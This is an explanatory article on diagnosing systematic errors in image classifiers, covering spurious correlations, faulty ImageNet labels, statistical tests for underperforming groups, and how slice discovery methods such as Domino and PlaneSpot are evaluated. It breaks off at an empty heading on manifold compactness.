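# Telling spurious correlations from genuine concepts in the errors of vision models

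## Systematic errors, concepts and learned correlations

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "bird" or "no bird", to a picture. Developers usually summarize its quality by its accuracy, the share of test pictures it labels correctly. A classifier with high accuracy can still fail repeatedly on one kind of picture, and if that kind is uncommon, the failures barely lower its accuracy. Such failures are called systematic errors. Some come from a correlation in the training pictures that the classifier should not have learned, and others from too few training examples of an unusual subject. Some apparent clusters of failures are due to chance.

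### How a classifier learns, and how people test it

Nobody knows how to write a pixel-by-pixel rule for recognising a cat, so developers let a program find the rule. In a University of Michigan lecture, Johnson (2019) described three steps: collect images with labels, train a classifier on them, and evaluate it on new images. The classifier is nearly always a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program gives the network a labelled picture, measures the difference between the output and the label, and changes the adjustable numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over the whole collection. The evaluation must use pictures that were not used in training, because a network can memorise its training pictures.

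Nothing in the training procedure indicates which part of a picture ought to matter. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that, to a classifier, a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural than any other property that predicts the label equally well. The usual test does not catch the problem, because developers commonly shuffle their images before dividing them into training and test sets. A coincidence in the training set then also appears in the test set, and a network that exploits it scores well on both. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) criticise this shuffling in *Invariant Risk Minimization*.

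### Embeddings and CLIP

Before predicting a label, the network turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. These numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point, and in a well-trained network similar pictures lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings drawn as arrows. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

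CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, maps images and text into the same space. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe gathering 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text, then training two networks together, one for images and one for text, whose outputs have the same length. Each training step takes a batch of N image-text pairs, computes the similarity of all N × N possible pairings, and adjusts both networks to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N false ones. With their batch size of 32,768, each step compares over a billion pairings.

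The result can classify pictures without further training. To separate cows from camels, a user embeds the phrases "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a camel" and picks the one whose embedding is closer to the picture's. The same comparison helps find systematic errors. An algorithm can group failures whose embeddings are close together and then look up the phrase nearest to the group.

Images can, however, be close together in an embedding because they were captured or processed in similar ways, even when their subjects differ. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) examined 47 image networks and recovered properties such as JPEG compression strength and camera make from their embeddings, often from differences too slight to see. Among the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph, 70% came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not)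 in one CLIP model, compared with 53% in a network trained on ordinary labels. The images in a tight cluster of failures may therefore share a camera rather than a subject.

### Slices, concepts and coherence

A *slice* is a set of images that share an attribute, such as photos of vintage cars, the example in Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*. "Subgroup" and "subpopulation" mean much the same. An *error slice* is a slice on which the model does clearly worse than on comparable images. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) calls an error slice a blindspot and the model's failure on it a systemic error.

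The *performance gap* is the accuracy on a comparison set minus the accuracy on the slice. Researchers choose how large this gap must be for performance on the slice to count as "clearly worse". Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, required a gap of ten percentage points when they built their test cases. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, illustrate their definition with a gap of twenty.

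A *concept* is an attribute that people, or experts in the field, can recognise and name, such as "taken at night". *Coherence* is the degree to which one concept unites the images in a slice. A set of snowy street scenes, for example, is highly coherent. Coherence matters because acting on a finding requires a *description*, a statement in words of the group on which the model is thought to fail. Johnson and colleagues imagine a company whose driving software misses stop signs in snow. With that description, the company can send cars out to photograph snowy roads or hold back the launch in cold regions. If the description is wrong, the effort is wasted and may make the software worse elsewhere. A *correct description* is one for which the model does worse on new images that match it, not only on the images that suggested it.

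*Slice discovery methods* search for coherent error slices without being told which groups to check. Domino, by Eyuboglu and colleagues, embeds the images with CLIP or a similar model, clusters them by embedding, true label and the classifier's prediction, and describes each cluster with the phrase that fits it best.

### Cows, camels and what models pick up

The standard illustration of a learned correlation is a thought experiment from Arjovsky and colleagues. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most of camels show desert. A network trained to tell the two animals apart can reduce its training error by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

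A model *relies* on a feature if adding or removing that feature changes its prediction, and this network relies on the landscape. The animal's shape is a *core feature* because people judge it to be part of the thing the label names. The landscape is a *spurious feature* because the model relies on it when, by some stated standard, it should not. The standard is a matter of judgement, as *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) argues.

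*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) provides evidence that a vision model can fail to recognise a cow outside a pasture. It shows a commercial image tagger's results on three photographs of cows. The tagger correctly labelled a cow in a pasture with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For the third photograph, its most specific label for the cow was "mammal".

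Beery and colleagues tested a classifier on pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. The classifier, trained on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest, mislabelled 19% of new pictures from those sites and 41% of pictures from sites absent from its training data. Differences in scenery may explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it. When the researchers cropped the pictures to the animal, which removes most of the background, the error still rose from 8% at the old sites to 20% at the new ones. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also differ between sites and may contribute to the errors.

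Larger and newer models still have this problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 CLIP-type models on UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures. Each shows a city car or a country car pasted onto a city or country background, beside an object such as a traffic light or a cow. The combinations form eight groups, and each model's score is its accuracy on its worst group. Three models that all scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet, the standard test of general object recognition, scored 31%, 74% and 86% on their worst groups. Model size correlated with ImageNet accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.68) but barely with worst-group accuracy (0.05). Pasted pictures exaggerate the mismatch between car and setting, so the exact figures may not carry over to ordinary photographs, but they do show that average accuracy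 is a poor guide to accuracy on the worst group.

### A bird detector with one fault and two error slices

The following numbers are invented, so the cause of the errors is certain. Suppose that most of the bird photographs in a training set included sky, and that a bird detector trained on the set learned to rely partly on the sky. A tester runs the detector on 400 new pictures.

| | Sky in the picture | No sky |
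|---|---|---|
| **Bird** | 171 of 180 correct (95%) | 10 of 20 correct (50%) |
| **No bird** | 8 of 20 correct (40%) | 175 of 180 correct (97%) |

The detector gets 364 pictures right, an accuracy of 91%. A program that looked only for sky, and answered "bird" whenever it found some, would get 360 right, or 90%. The detector is better than this program, though their overall accuracies barely differ. It gets 18 right of the 40 pictures that show a bird without sky or sky without a bird, and the program would get all 40 wrong.

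Those 40 pictures are a tenth of the test but account for 22 of the 36 errors. They form two slices. In the slice of birds without sky, the detector misses ten of twenty birds, a performance gap of about 40 points from its 90.5% accuracy on all birds. In the slice of skies without birds, it raises false alarms on twelve of twenty pictures, a gap of about 51 points from its accuracy on all birdless pictures. The same learned correlation produced both the misses and the false alarms. Eyuboglu and colleagues state the general rule that a model relying on a cue correlated with the label performs worse wherever cue and label disagree, whichever of the two is missing.

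An auditor can easily miss this. If an algorithm returns the two slices as separate items, the auditor may count two faults and collect more pictures for each. An auditor who searches only the bird pictures will find only the missed birds. Johnson and colleagues searched one class at a time, as earlier work had done, and in that setting every error is an object the model failed to detect.

The pair of slices also helps show whether sky caused the errors. With real pictures, the table alone would not prove that it did, because birds without sky might be harder to spot, half hidden in leaves. That explanation is much less plausible for false alarms in empty skies.

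### Nameable or not, correlated or not

Two questions about a model's errors have separate answers: can people name the pattern in the errors, and does the pattern come from a correlation that the model learned? Asking whether the pattern is a spurious correlation or a genuine concept combines these questions, although it can be both. Sky, for example, is a genuine concept that also misleads the bird detector. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, listing finding a coherent group of errors and explaining its cause as two distinct challenges.

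| | From a learned correlation | Not from a learned correlation |
|---|---|---|
| **People can name it** | Birds without sky; melanomas without ink marks | Race cars; car interiors |
| **People cannot name it** | Faint pixel patterns that predict the label | Scattered mistakes |

In medicine, the correlated object is sometimes easy to name. Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before photographing it. In a survey of known failures, Eyuboglu and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which melanoma detectors had come to rely on the ink and did worse on lesions without it. The survey also includes programs that seemed able to tell a person's sex from a photograph of the iris. Later work suggested that they were detecting mascara, which would again produce two error slices, women without mascara and men with it.

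A group can be just as easy to name when no misleading cue causes its errors. Stanford AI Lab ran Domino on a widely used classifier and found that the classifier seemed to perform poorly on race cars and on cars photographed from the inside. Both are rare kinds of car picture. A rare group adds little to the total training error, so training does little to correct the mistakes on it. Wrong labels in the training set can have a similar effect, for example when annotators from one country label street signs from another.

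Some errors are hard to classify. Object recognisers do worse on household goods from poorer and non-Western homes, partly because the goods look different and partly because their surroundings differ. Eyuboglu and colleagues class this as a rare-group error, though the effect of the surroundings looks much like the spurious correlation in the cow-on-the-beach example.

Some patterns predict the label but have no name. Ilyas and colleagues found many of them in standard image datasets, too faint for people to perceive but still useful to a classifier on new images. The compression traces that Ramos and colleagues recovered are a borderline case, because engineers have a word for them but nobody would think of it by looking at the images.

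The remaining mistakes have nothing in common. The bird detector also missed nine birds that did have sky behind them. Perhaps one was blurred, one was a speck in the distance and one was a kite mislabelled as a bird. A group made up of these nine would have a 100% error rate, but no shared feature would describe it. Slice discovery methods can also return such groups, and Konforti and colleagues warn that some slices reflect noise rather than a systematic failure.

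### What an auditor has to settle

The bird table was easy to read because someone had already sorted the pictures by sky. In practice, an auditor isn't told which attribute to sort by. *SPELUNKA* (2026), a paper on finding unanticipated associations in models like CLIP, describes identifying the spurious correlations such a model has learned as a continuing challenge, because no one knows all of them beforehand. An auditor therefore starts from a cluster of failures and works back to a cause. Checking first that the model really does worse on that group saves the effort of explaining a difference that doesn't exist.

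1. Are the errors really errors, or are the labels wrong, and does the model do worse on this group than on comparable images?
2. Does one concept unite the group, judging first by how similar the images are and then by the attributes that people can name in them?
3. Does the description predict errors on new images?
4. Does the model rely on a feature that correlates with the label, so that changing the feature changes the prediction?
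5. If it does, is that feature spurious, and by what standard?
6. If nobody can name the pattern, is there still a pattern?
7. How much of this evidence does it take to call the failure real and interpretable?

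## Checking that the errors are errors and that the group does worse

A test counts an error whenever the classifier's answer differs from the label, but sometimes the label is wrong. Wrong labels often come in clusters, because annotators misunderstood a category or had to name one object in a crowded scene. A slice discovery method can then return a coherent group of "errors" that the model actually got right. An auditor has to check the labels first, since every later measurement depends on them.

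### How labels create false errors

ImageNet's makers searched the internet for pictures of each of 1,000 categories, then asked people whether each picture showed its category. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) describes problems that can arise with this procedure. Each picture gets one label even if it shows several objects. Annotators who consider one label at a time may accept "quill" for a feather boa. Some categories are duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and nothing in the picture shows which one the label uses.

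The category "desktop computer" shows how much a labelling fault can look like a systematic error. More than three quarters of its pictures also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are ImageNet categories too. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model choosing at random among the correct labels would score about 30% on this category. An auditor of such a model would see a large, coherent error slice, even though the model had never named an absent object. Two strong classifiers scored 71%, which suggests that they had learned which object the labels tend to name.

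Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-annotated all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing. Seven trained annotators drew boxes around the objects that a person notices on first viewing. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the pictures showed more than one category, and 3.8% showed none. Some corrections took investigation, such as tracing one photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah to confirm that a "Saharan horned viper" was a sidewinder, a snake that looks almost identical to non-experts.

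The new labels raised accuracy by at most 1.2 points for classifiers trained on ImageNet, but by five or six points for general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4. A classifier trained on ImageNet probably learns the dataset's labelling habits as well as how to recognise the objects. The same faulty test labels can therefore produce more false errors in a model trained on other data.

Object detectors must also locate each object, so a correct detection counts as a false alarm if the annotator overlooked that object. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) describes a re-annotation of four detection datasets that added missing objects and removed or corrected inaccurate annotations.

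### What experts found among the mistakes

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed every apparent mistake that one large classifier made on 20,000 ImageNet pictures. Earlier reviewers had approved several labels for many of these pictures, which removed the most obvious false errors, but 676 apparent mistakes remained. A panel of five examined them, sometimes at length. For example, to decide whether a yellow car was a taxi, they identified the city from a bridge in the background and looked up what its taxis looked like.

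The panel removed 298 of the 676 (44%) because the model was right, the label was faulty or the case was unclear. In 64% of the remaining 378, the model confused two similar categories, such as two breeds of dog. Another 14% involved an object that ImageNet has no category for, such as a chinchilla that the model called a hamster, and 8% involved an unusual example of its category. The panel attributed the last 14% to spurious correlations. In one of these, the model reported a desktop computer in a scene that suggested one but contained none.

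That makes about 52 candidates for a spurious correlation among 676 apparent mistakes, or 8%. This figure is based on the panel's impression of the pictures, since nobody tested what the model had relied on. The panel still rated 41% of the mistakes left after its review as "major", meaning that a person who understood the categories would find them obviously wrong.

### Why failures collect faulty labels

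The failures an auditor examines contain far more faulty labels than a random sample does. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this with 66 classifiers and the annotations from Volkov and colleagues. Guo counted 11.1% of all labels as wrong, compared with 28% among the pictures that one standard network got wrong and 61% among the 1,892 that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Of those 1,892, another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object, and these are the pictures that a search for hard pictures is meant to find.

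Let π be the share of all pictures that are wrongly labelled, f the share of all pictures that all 66 classifiers fail on, and c the share of wrongly labelled pictures that they all fail on. Wrongly labelled pictures then make up πc/f of the failures. With π = 11.1%, f = 3.8% and πc/f = 61%, c is about 21%, and all 66 classifiers fail on fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled pictures.

Wrong labels can account for many of the apparent errors even in a test set that has few of them. In CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, only 0.8% of the labels disagree with the most common human answer, but about half of the few pictures that several strong classifiers all got wrong had wrong labels.

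AI models can help check labels but cannot yet replace people. Guo asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to judge labels, and counted a label as wrong if both rejected it. On ImageNet pictures that classifiers had failed, the two models together caught 68% of the wrong labels, and 86% of their rejections were correct. On ImageNet-A, another collection of difficult pictures, they caught only one of the 14 or so wrong labels that a human annotator found. People also disagree with each other, and the re-annotations by Beyer and colleagues and by Volkov and colleagues conflict on 14% of ImageNet's original labels. A sensible auditor marks doubtful pictures as undecided and calculates the result twice, once counting them as errors and once as correct answers.

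An auditor should recheck correct answers as well as errors, in both the slice and the comparison set. Rechecking only the errors can only raise the model's accuracy, because it misses cases where the model and the label share a mistake. Guo rescored the ImageNet pictures in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of pictures that CLIP could not classify. Adding the newly found labels while keeping the old ones raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. A stricter scoring, which accepted only objects that the annotators had found and left out pictures with no ImageNet category, raised the same model's accuracy only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because the model lost credit for answers that had matched a wrong label.

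### Three definitions of doing worse

Even when the labels are correct, "the model does worse on this group" needs a definition. Two of the three definitions below use accuracy. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses risk, which is the average loss. The loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse.

| | The group does worse if | Comparison set | Threshold |
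|---|---|---|---|
| Eyuboglu and colleagues | accuracy(slice) < accuracy(rest) − ε | All images outside the slice | ε = 10 points in their tests |
| Johnson and colleagues | accuracy(class) − accuracy(group) > τ | All images with the same true label | τ = 20 points in their main analysis |
| Yu and colleagues | risk(slice) > risk(all) + ε | All images, including the slice | ε left open |

If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, risk is the error rate. Other losses also depend on the model's confidence. Under the common logarithmic loss, the loss for a correct answer is 0.60 if the model gave it a probability of 55%, and 0.01 if the probability was 99%. A group can therefore have a high risk without containing extra errors.

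Whether a group seems to do much worse can depend on which images it is compared with. Johnson and colleagues had a model that found the broccoli in 58% of all broccoli images, but in 88% of the 100 images that CLIP rated closest to the phrase "a photo of broccoli". If a hypothetical slice made up a fifth of the broccoli images and the model was right on half of it, its accuracy there would be 10 points lower than on the rest of the broccoli images, but 38 points lower than on the 100 images CLIP rated closest.

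| Compared with | Accuracy there | Gap | Over 20 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All broccoli images | 58% | 8 | No |
| The other broccoli images | 60% | 10 | No |
| The average of the five object types in the study | 73% | 23 | Yes |
| The 100 images closest to "a photo of broccoli" | 88% | 38 | Yes |

The first two rows differ because the full set includes the slice, which lowers the full set's average. If the slice makes up a share s of the set, the gap to the whole set is (1 − s) times the gap to the rest, which here is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The difference is small for a rare slice, but the gap is halved for a slice that makes up half the data.

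The model does poorly on the slice in the third row mainly because it is poor at recognizing broccoli in general. Describing the slice as "broccoli on pizza" would lead the developers to work on the wrong problem. For most audits, images with the same true label are the better comparison.

Johnson and colleagues had a reason for the comparison in the fourth row, though it looks rigged. They also used CLIP to find new images for each group, and they suspected that CLIP tends to select clear, typical views. Choosing both sets in the same way should cancel some of that bias. In their user study, 51% of the descriptions passed the 20-point test under this comparison, and 37% passed when the comparison set was the whole class. An auditor who picks the comparison after seeing the results can therefore change many verdicts.

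None of these comparisons will reveal a model that performs equally badly on every group. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses a definition that can, because it subtracts a chosen target from the group's performance. A fixed target suits a safety requirement, such as a minimum share of stop signs that a car must recognise.

### The zebras that always seem to fail

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* shows how a search for errors can mislead, using the example of a model that is right on 90% of images of zebras with people. Suppose there are 200 such images and the model classifies 180 of them correctly. A slice discovery method that returns only the other 20 will show the auditor a coherent group, "zebras with people", with an accuracy of zero. But if the model is also right on 90% of all zebra images, it does no worse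 on zebras with people than on zebras overall.

The search selects for errors by design. The method of Yu and colleagues, for instance, chooses a limited number of images to maximise the sum of their losses plus a bonus for images that lie close together. Misclassified images have high losses, so the method favours them over correctly classified neighbours that show the same thing. The accuracy inside a returned slice is therefore a poor guide to the model's accuracy on the concept that the slice suggests.

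New images remove this distortion, as long as the people selecting them do not know which ones the model got wrong. Johnson and colleagues hid the model's error rate from the people who chose the images for each group.

### How often chance produces a bad group

Unbiased samples also produce groups that look bad. Take a model that is right on 70% of images and draw 100 random groups of 15. Nothing distinguishes these groups, and a typical one will have ten or eleven correct answers. The binomial formula gives the chance that a group has seven or fewer:

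P(7 or fewer) = Σ C(15, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(15−k), for k from 0 to 7, ≈ 0.05

About five of the 100 groups will therefore show an accuracy of 47% or less, low enough to pass a 20-point test. By contrast, if the true accuracy were 70%, a group of 40 images would have 13 or fewer correct answers (33%) only about once in 900,000 groups. Johnson and colleagues judged each description on between 15 and 40 new images, so some of their verdicts have much stronger evidence than others.

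Small samples also hide real problems. If the true accuracy on a slice is 50%, half of all samples of 15 will have eight or more correct answers, and the 20-point test will miss the slice in those samples.

The risk of a false finding grows with the number of groups tested. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) points out that eight independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 34% chance of producing at least one. With 100 tests, the chance is over 99%. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes two kinds of correction. One limits the chance of any false finding. Its simplest version, the Bonferroni method, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The other is less strict and limits the expected proportion of false findings among those reported.

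The next table shows what the Bonferroni method demands if the model's normal accuracy is 70%.

| Images in the group | Correct answers needed to flag a single group | Correct answers needed to flag one of 100 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7 or fewer (47%) | 3 or fewer (20%) |
| 40 | 22 or fewer (55%) | 17 or fewer (43%) |

An auditor testing 100 groups of 15 images each would recognise a slice with a true accuracy of 33% only about one time in five, but would succeed about nine times in ten if each group had 40 images. Detecting smaller gaps takes far more images. Even when testing a single group, an auditor needs about 140 images to detect a fall in accuracy from 70% to 60% four times in five. These figures assume that the images are independent, and 40 frames from one video provide much less evidence than 40 separate photographs.

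Using separate data for searching and testing reduces the correction needed for multiple comparisons. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) searches one part of the data for weak groups and tests them on another. The method works on tables of attributes, but its test can also be used on images. For each group, the test draws 1,000 random groups with the same size and mix of true labels, and counts how many do at least as badly. Because the search doesn't use the test data, the correction needs to cover only the groups tested. An auditor who searches and tests on the same images has to correct for every group the search considered, which may be thousands.

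With enough images, even a trivial gap will pass a significance test. Chung and colleagues therefore also require a minimum effect size, which measures the gap relative to how much the losses vary within the two sets. For accuracy, the thresholds ε and τ rule out trivial gaps.

### A procedure for checking a group

1. Before the search, set aside images that the slice discovery method will not see.
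2. Fix the comparison set and the minimum gap in advance. Images with the same true label are the usual comparison.
3. Fill each group with images from the reserved set, without looking at the model's answers. Forty is a reasonable minimum for large gaps such as the one between 70% and 33%.
4. Have people recheck the labels in both sets, again without seeing the model's answers, and mark the doubtful ones.
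5. Calculate the gap, and compare it with the gaps of random groups that have the same size and mix of labels.
6. Correct for the number of groups tested, or for the number searched if there were no reserved images.
7. Report the gap from the reserved images, since the one from the search is likely to be too large. If the sample was too small to settle the matter, collect more images before treating the group as safe.

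## Judging by image similarity whether a group shares one concept

Once an auditor has established that a model really does worse on a group of images, they must judge whether the images share one concept. People can do this by looking, but they need a method to assemble the group first, because a test set may contain tens of thousands of images. Most slice discovery methods search an embedding for errors that lie close together and treat the closeness as a sign that the images have something in common. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2022) openly states this as an assumption. Similar images lie close together as a by-product of training, and researchers don't know how much this depends on the network's design.

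### How Domino forms and describes a group

Domino first embeds each image with CLIP and shortens long embeddings to 128 numbers. CLIP represents X-rays poorly, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained similar networks on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports.

Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the images as if each had come from one of several overlapping clusters. For every cluster j, the model estimates its share of the images, the centre and spread of its embeddings, its mix of true labels and its mix of predictions. It chooses these values to maximise

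Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

where zᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ its true label and ŷᵢ the classifier's prediction. Because labels and predictions enter separately, missed birds and false alarms tend to end up in different clusters.

The exponent γ sets how much the errors count relative to the embedding. If two clusters of bird pictures have equal size and spread, and the classifier answers "no bird" for 80% of the pictures in cluster A and 10% of those in cluster B, then a missed bird is eight times as likely to belong to A as to B, judging by the prediction alone. With γ = 10, the value that Eyuboglu and colleagues used, this factor becomes 8¹⁰, or about a billion. The embedding can still outweigh it, because the probabilities of its 128 coordinates multiply too. If the picture lies at the centre of B and 0.57 standard deviations from the centre of A in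 each coordinate, the embedding makes B about a billion times as probable as A. With γ = 1, the embedding would nearly always determine the picture's cluster. Eyuboglu and colleagues had also tried a simpler method, adding the loss to the embedding as one more number, but the other numbers seemed to outweigh it.

The model fits 25 clusters, and Domino returns those in which the predictions differ most from the labels.

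To describe a cluster, Domino averages the embeddings of the cluster's images and subtracts the average embedding of the cluster's most common class. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a cluster of racing cars might be "car". Domino then compares the result with the embeddings of thousands of phrases and returns the best match. For ImageNet, each phrase was "a photo of" followed by one of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia.

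Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues report in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino* that Domino found slices of car pictures showing race cars, car interiors, vintage trucks, police vehicles and cars driving off-road. The images in another slice seemed to have nothing in common.

### Spotlight, Barlow and PlaneSpot

Spotlight searches for one region of high loss at a time. It gives each image a weight that falls with distance from a centre μ:

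kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

xᵢ is the image's embedding in the classifier's own last hidden layer, and a larger τ makes the region smaller. Spotlight adjusts μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss while keeping the total weight above a minimum. D'Eon and colleagues set this minimum at 2% of the images for vision models. Spotlight then reduces the losses of the images it has found and searches again. Domino divides up the whole embedding, whereas Spotlight leaves out regions where the model does well.

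Barlow, the method introduced in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), uses single coordinates of an embedding instead of distances. The embedding comes from a network trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because people can interpret the coordinates of such networks more easily. Barlow fits a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no splits on these coordinates, to predict where the classifier fails. In one example, the tree split images of purses on a coordinate that seemed to respond to buckles. The classifier's error rate was 31% on all purses and 42% on those with a low value for that coordinate.

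PlaneSpot reduces the classifier's embedding to two dimensions, because clustering is usually easier in fewer dimensions. It adds the classifier's confidence in the correct class as a third coordinate, fits a mixture model to the three coordinates, and ranks the resulting clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors.

### Precision at 10 and Domino's test

Testing such a method requires models with known faults. Eyuboglu and colleagues started from datasets with detailed annotations and altered the training data so that a model would probably fail on a chosen slice. In one example, they selected celebrity photographs so that neckties and eyeglasses usually appeared together, then trained a necktie detector. It correctly classified about 99% of people without neckties, but only about half of those wearing eyeglasses. A person can name the slice because it comes from an annotation.

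The score is precision at 10. Every method ranks the images in each group it returns, and the score is the share of the top ten that belong to the known slice:

P₁₀(T, G) = (number of the top ten images in G that belong to T) / 10

Konforti and colleagues match each known slice T with the returned group G that scores highest for it, then average the scores over the slices. In the necktie example, the top ten images in one of Domino's groups all showed people with eyeglasses and no tie, so the group scored 100%.

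This measure gives little information about the rest of the group. A method that finds ten images from a slice of a thousand can get a perfect score. Konforti and colleagues therefore also report the share of the known slice that the matched group contains. *GH-ESD* (2025), a paper on finding error slices in tasks such as object detection, explains that many studies omit such a figure because returned groups can split or merge the known slices, which makes the result depend on the rule for matching groups to slices.

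The full test had 1,235 settings, each with a trained model and at least one known slice. Of these, 984 used natural images, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used recordings of brain activity. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave the slice's exact name in 35% of settings. For natural images, its ten best phrases included the name or a synonym in 49% to 57% of settings, depending on why the model failed. These names were short labels from the datasets, so Domino may be less successful at naming faults that take a longer phrase to describe.

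Two comparisons suggest that a good score doesn't always reflect a meaningful embedding. In the first, Eyuboglu and colleagues simulated a classifier's predictions and scattered its errors at random outside the known slice, so that slice was probably the only one to find. The average precision at 10 was 57% with CLIP embeddings and about 34% with embeddings from an untrained network. Labels and predictions alone can apparently identify some of the slices.

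In the second comparison, where the slices came from a correlated cue, a baseline that sorted images by label and prediction did better than Domino's mixture model. The invented bird detector shows how this can happen. It raised 17 false alarms, 12 of them on pictures with sky, so ten false alarms picked at random would include about seven with sky. On this kind of fault, precision at 10 may be high without any clustering by similarity. The mixture model was much more useful for rare subjects and wrongly labelled groups, where its average precision of 64% was about double that of the next-best method.

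D’Eon and colleagues dispute the comparison with Spotlight, saying the results don't match their own experience. They suspect that the test used learning rates too low for Spotlight to work well. Domino's test also ran Spotlight for 1,000 optimisation steps, compared with 5,000 in the original work.

### SpotCheck's models with known faults

A model trained on real photographs may have faults that nobody planned, and if a method finds one, precision at 10 counts it as a failure. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* introduced SpotCheck to avoid this problem. It generates simple pictures of squares, circles, rectangles and text, and trains a classifier to detect whether a square is present. To create a fault, the researchers gave wrong labels to every training picture of a certain kind, such as those with an orange striped square and small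 text. The trained models were almost always wrong on the mislabeled kinds of picture and about 99% accurate on the rest, which makes unplanned faults unlikely.

SpotCheck uses four measures. T is again a true error slice, G a returned group, and |G| the number of images in G.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Blindspot precision | BP(G, T) = \|G ∩ T\| / \|G\| |
| Blindspot recall | BR(T) = \|U ∩ T\| / \|T\|, where U combines all groups with BP(G, T) ≥ λₚ |
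| Discovery rate | Share of true slices with BR(T) ≥ λᵣ |
| False discovery rate | Share of returned groups with BP(G, T) < λₚ for every true slice |

The researchers set both thresholds, λₚ and λᵣ, to 0.8 for the synthetic pictures.

Suppose a model fails on 100 images of zebras and 60 of elephants with people, and a method returns three groups:

- 50 images, of which 45 are zebras from the first slice, most of them with people (precision 0.90)
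- 40 images, of which 38 are other zebras from the first slice (precision 0.95)
- 20 images, of which ten are zebras from the first slice and ten are elephants from the second (precision 0.50 for each)

The first two groups together contain 83 of the 100 zebras, so the method has discovered the zebra slice. Counting them together makes sense because a person who saw both groups could work out that the model fails on zebras in general. The method has not discovered the elephant slice, so the discovery rate is one half. The third group mixes two concepts, so it counts as a false discovery even though the model fails on every image in it. The false discovery rate is therefore one third.

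The main test used 100 models with one to three faults each, and each method could return up to ten groups per model. The researchers repeated the test on photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, with the precision and recall thresholds both lowered to 0.5. They also ran a smaller test on bird photographs from the OpenImages collection, with thresholds of 0.5 for precision and 0.3 for recall.

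| | Discovery rate, SpotCheck | False discovery rate, SpotCheck | Discovery rate, COCO | Discovery rate, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Even with easier thresholds, the best method found fewer than half of the planned slices in COCO. All four methods did worse when a model had more faults. Earlier tests usually had only one fault per model, so they probably make the methods look better than they are.

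Many failures came from merging, as in the mixed group of zebras and elephants. When PlaneSpot missed a slice, on average 57% of that slice's images were in groups that mixed several true slices. In eight of the ten models the researchers examined because merging was especially common, a person could easily see the slices as separate clusters in the two-dimensional picture. The embedding had therefore kept the concepts apart, and the clustering algorithm had joined them.

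The faults are artificial, since few real models learn from data in which every example of some group is mislabeled. The researchers tried leaving the group out of the training data instead, but this produced none of the intended faults in 50 attempts. It is an open question whether natural faults are harder or easier to find.

### Manifold compactness

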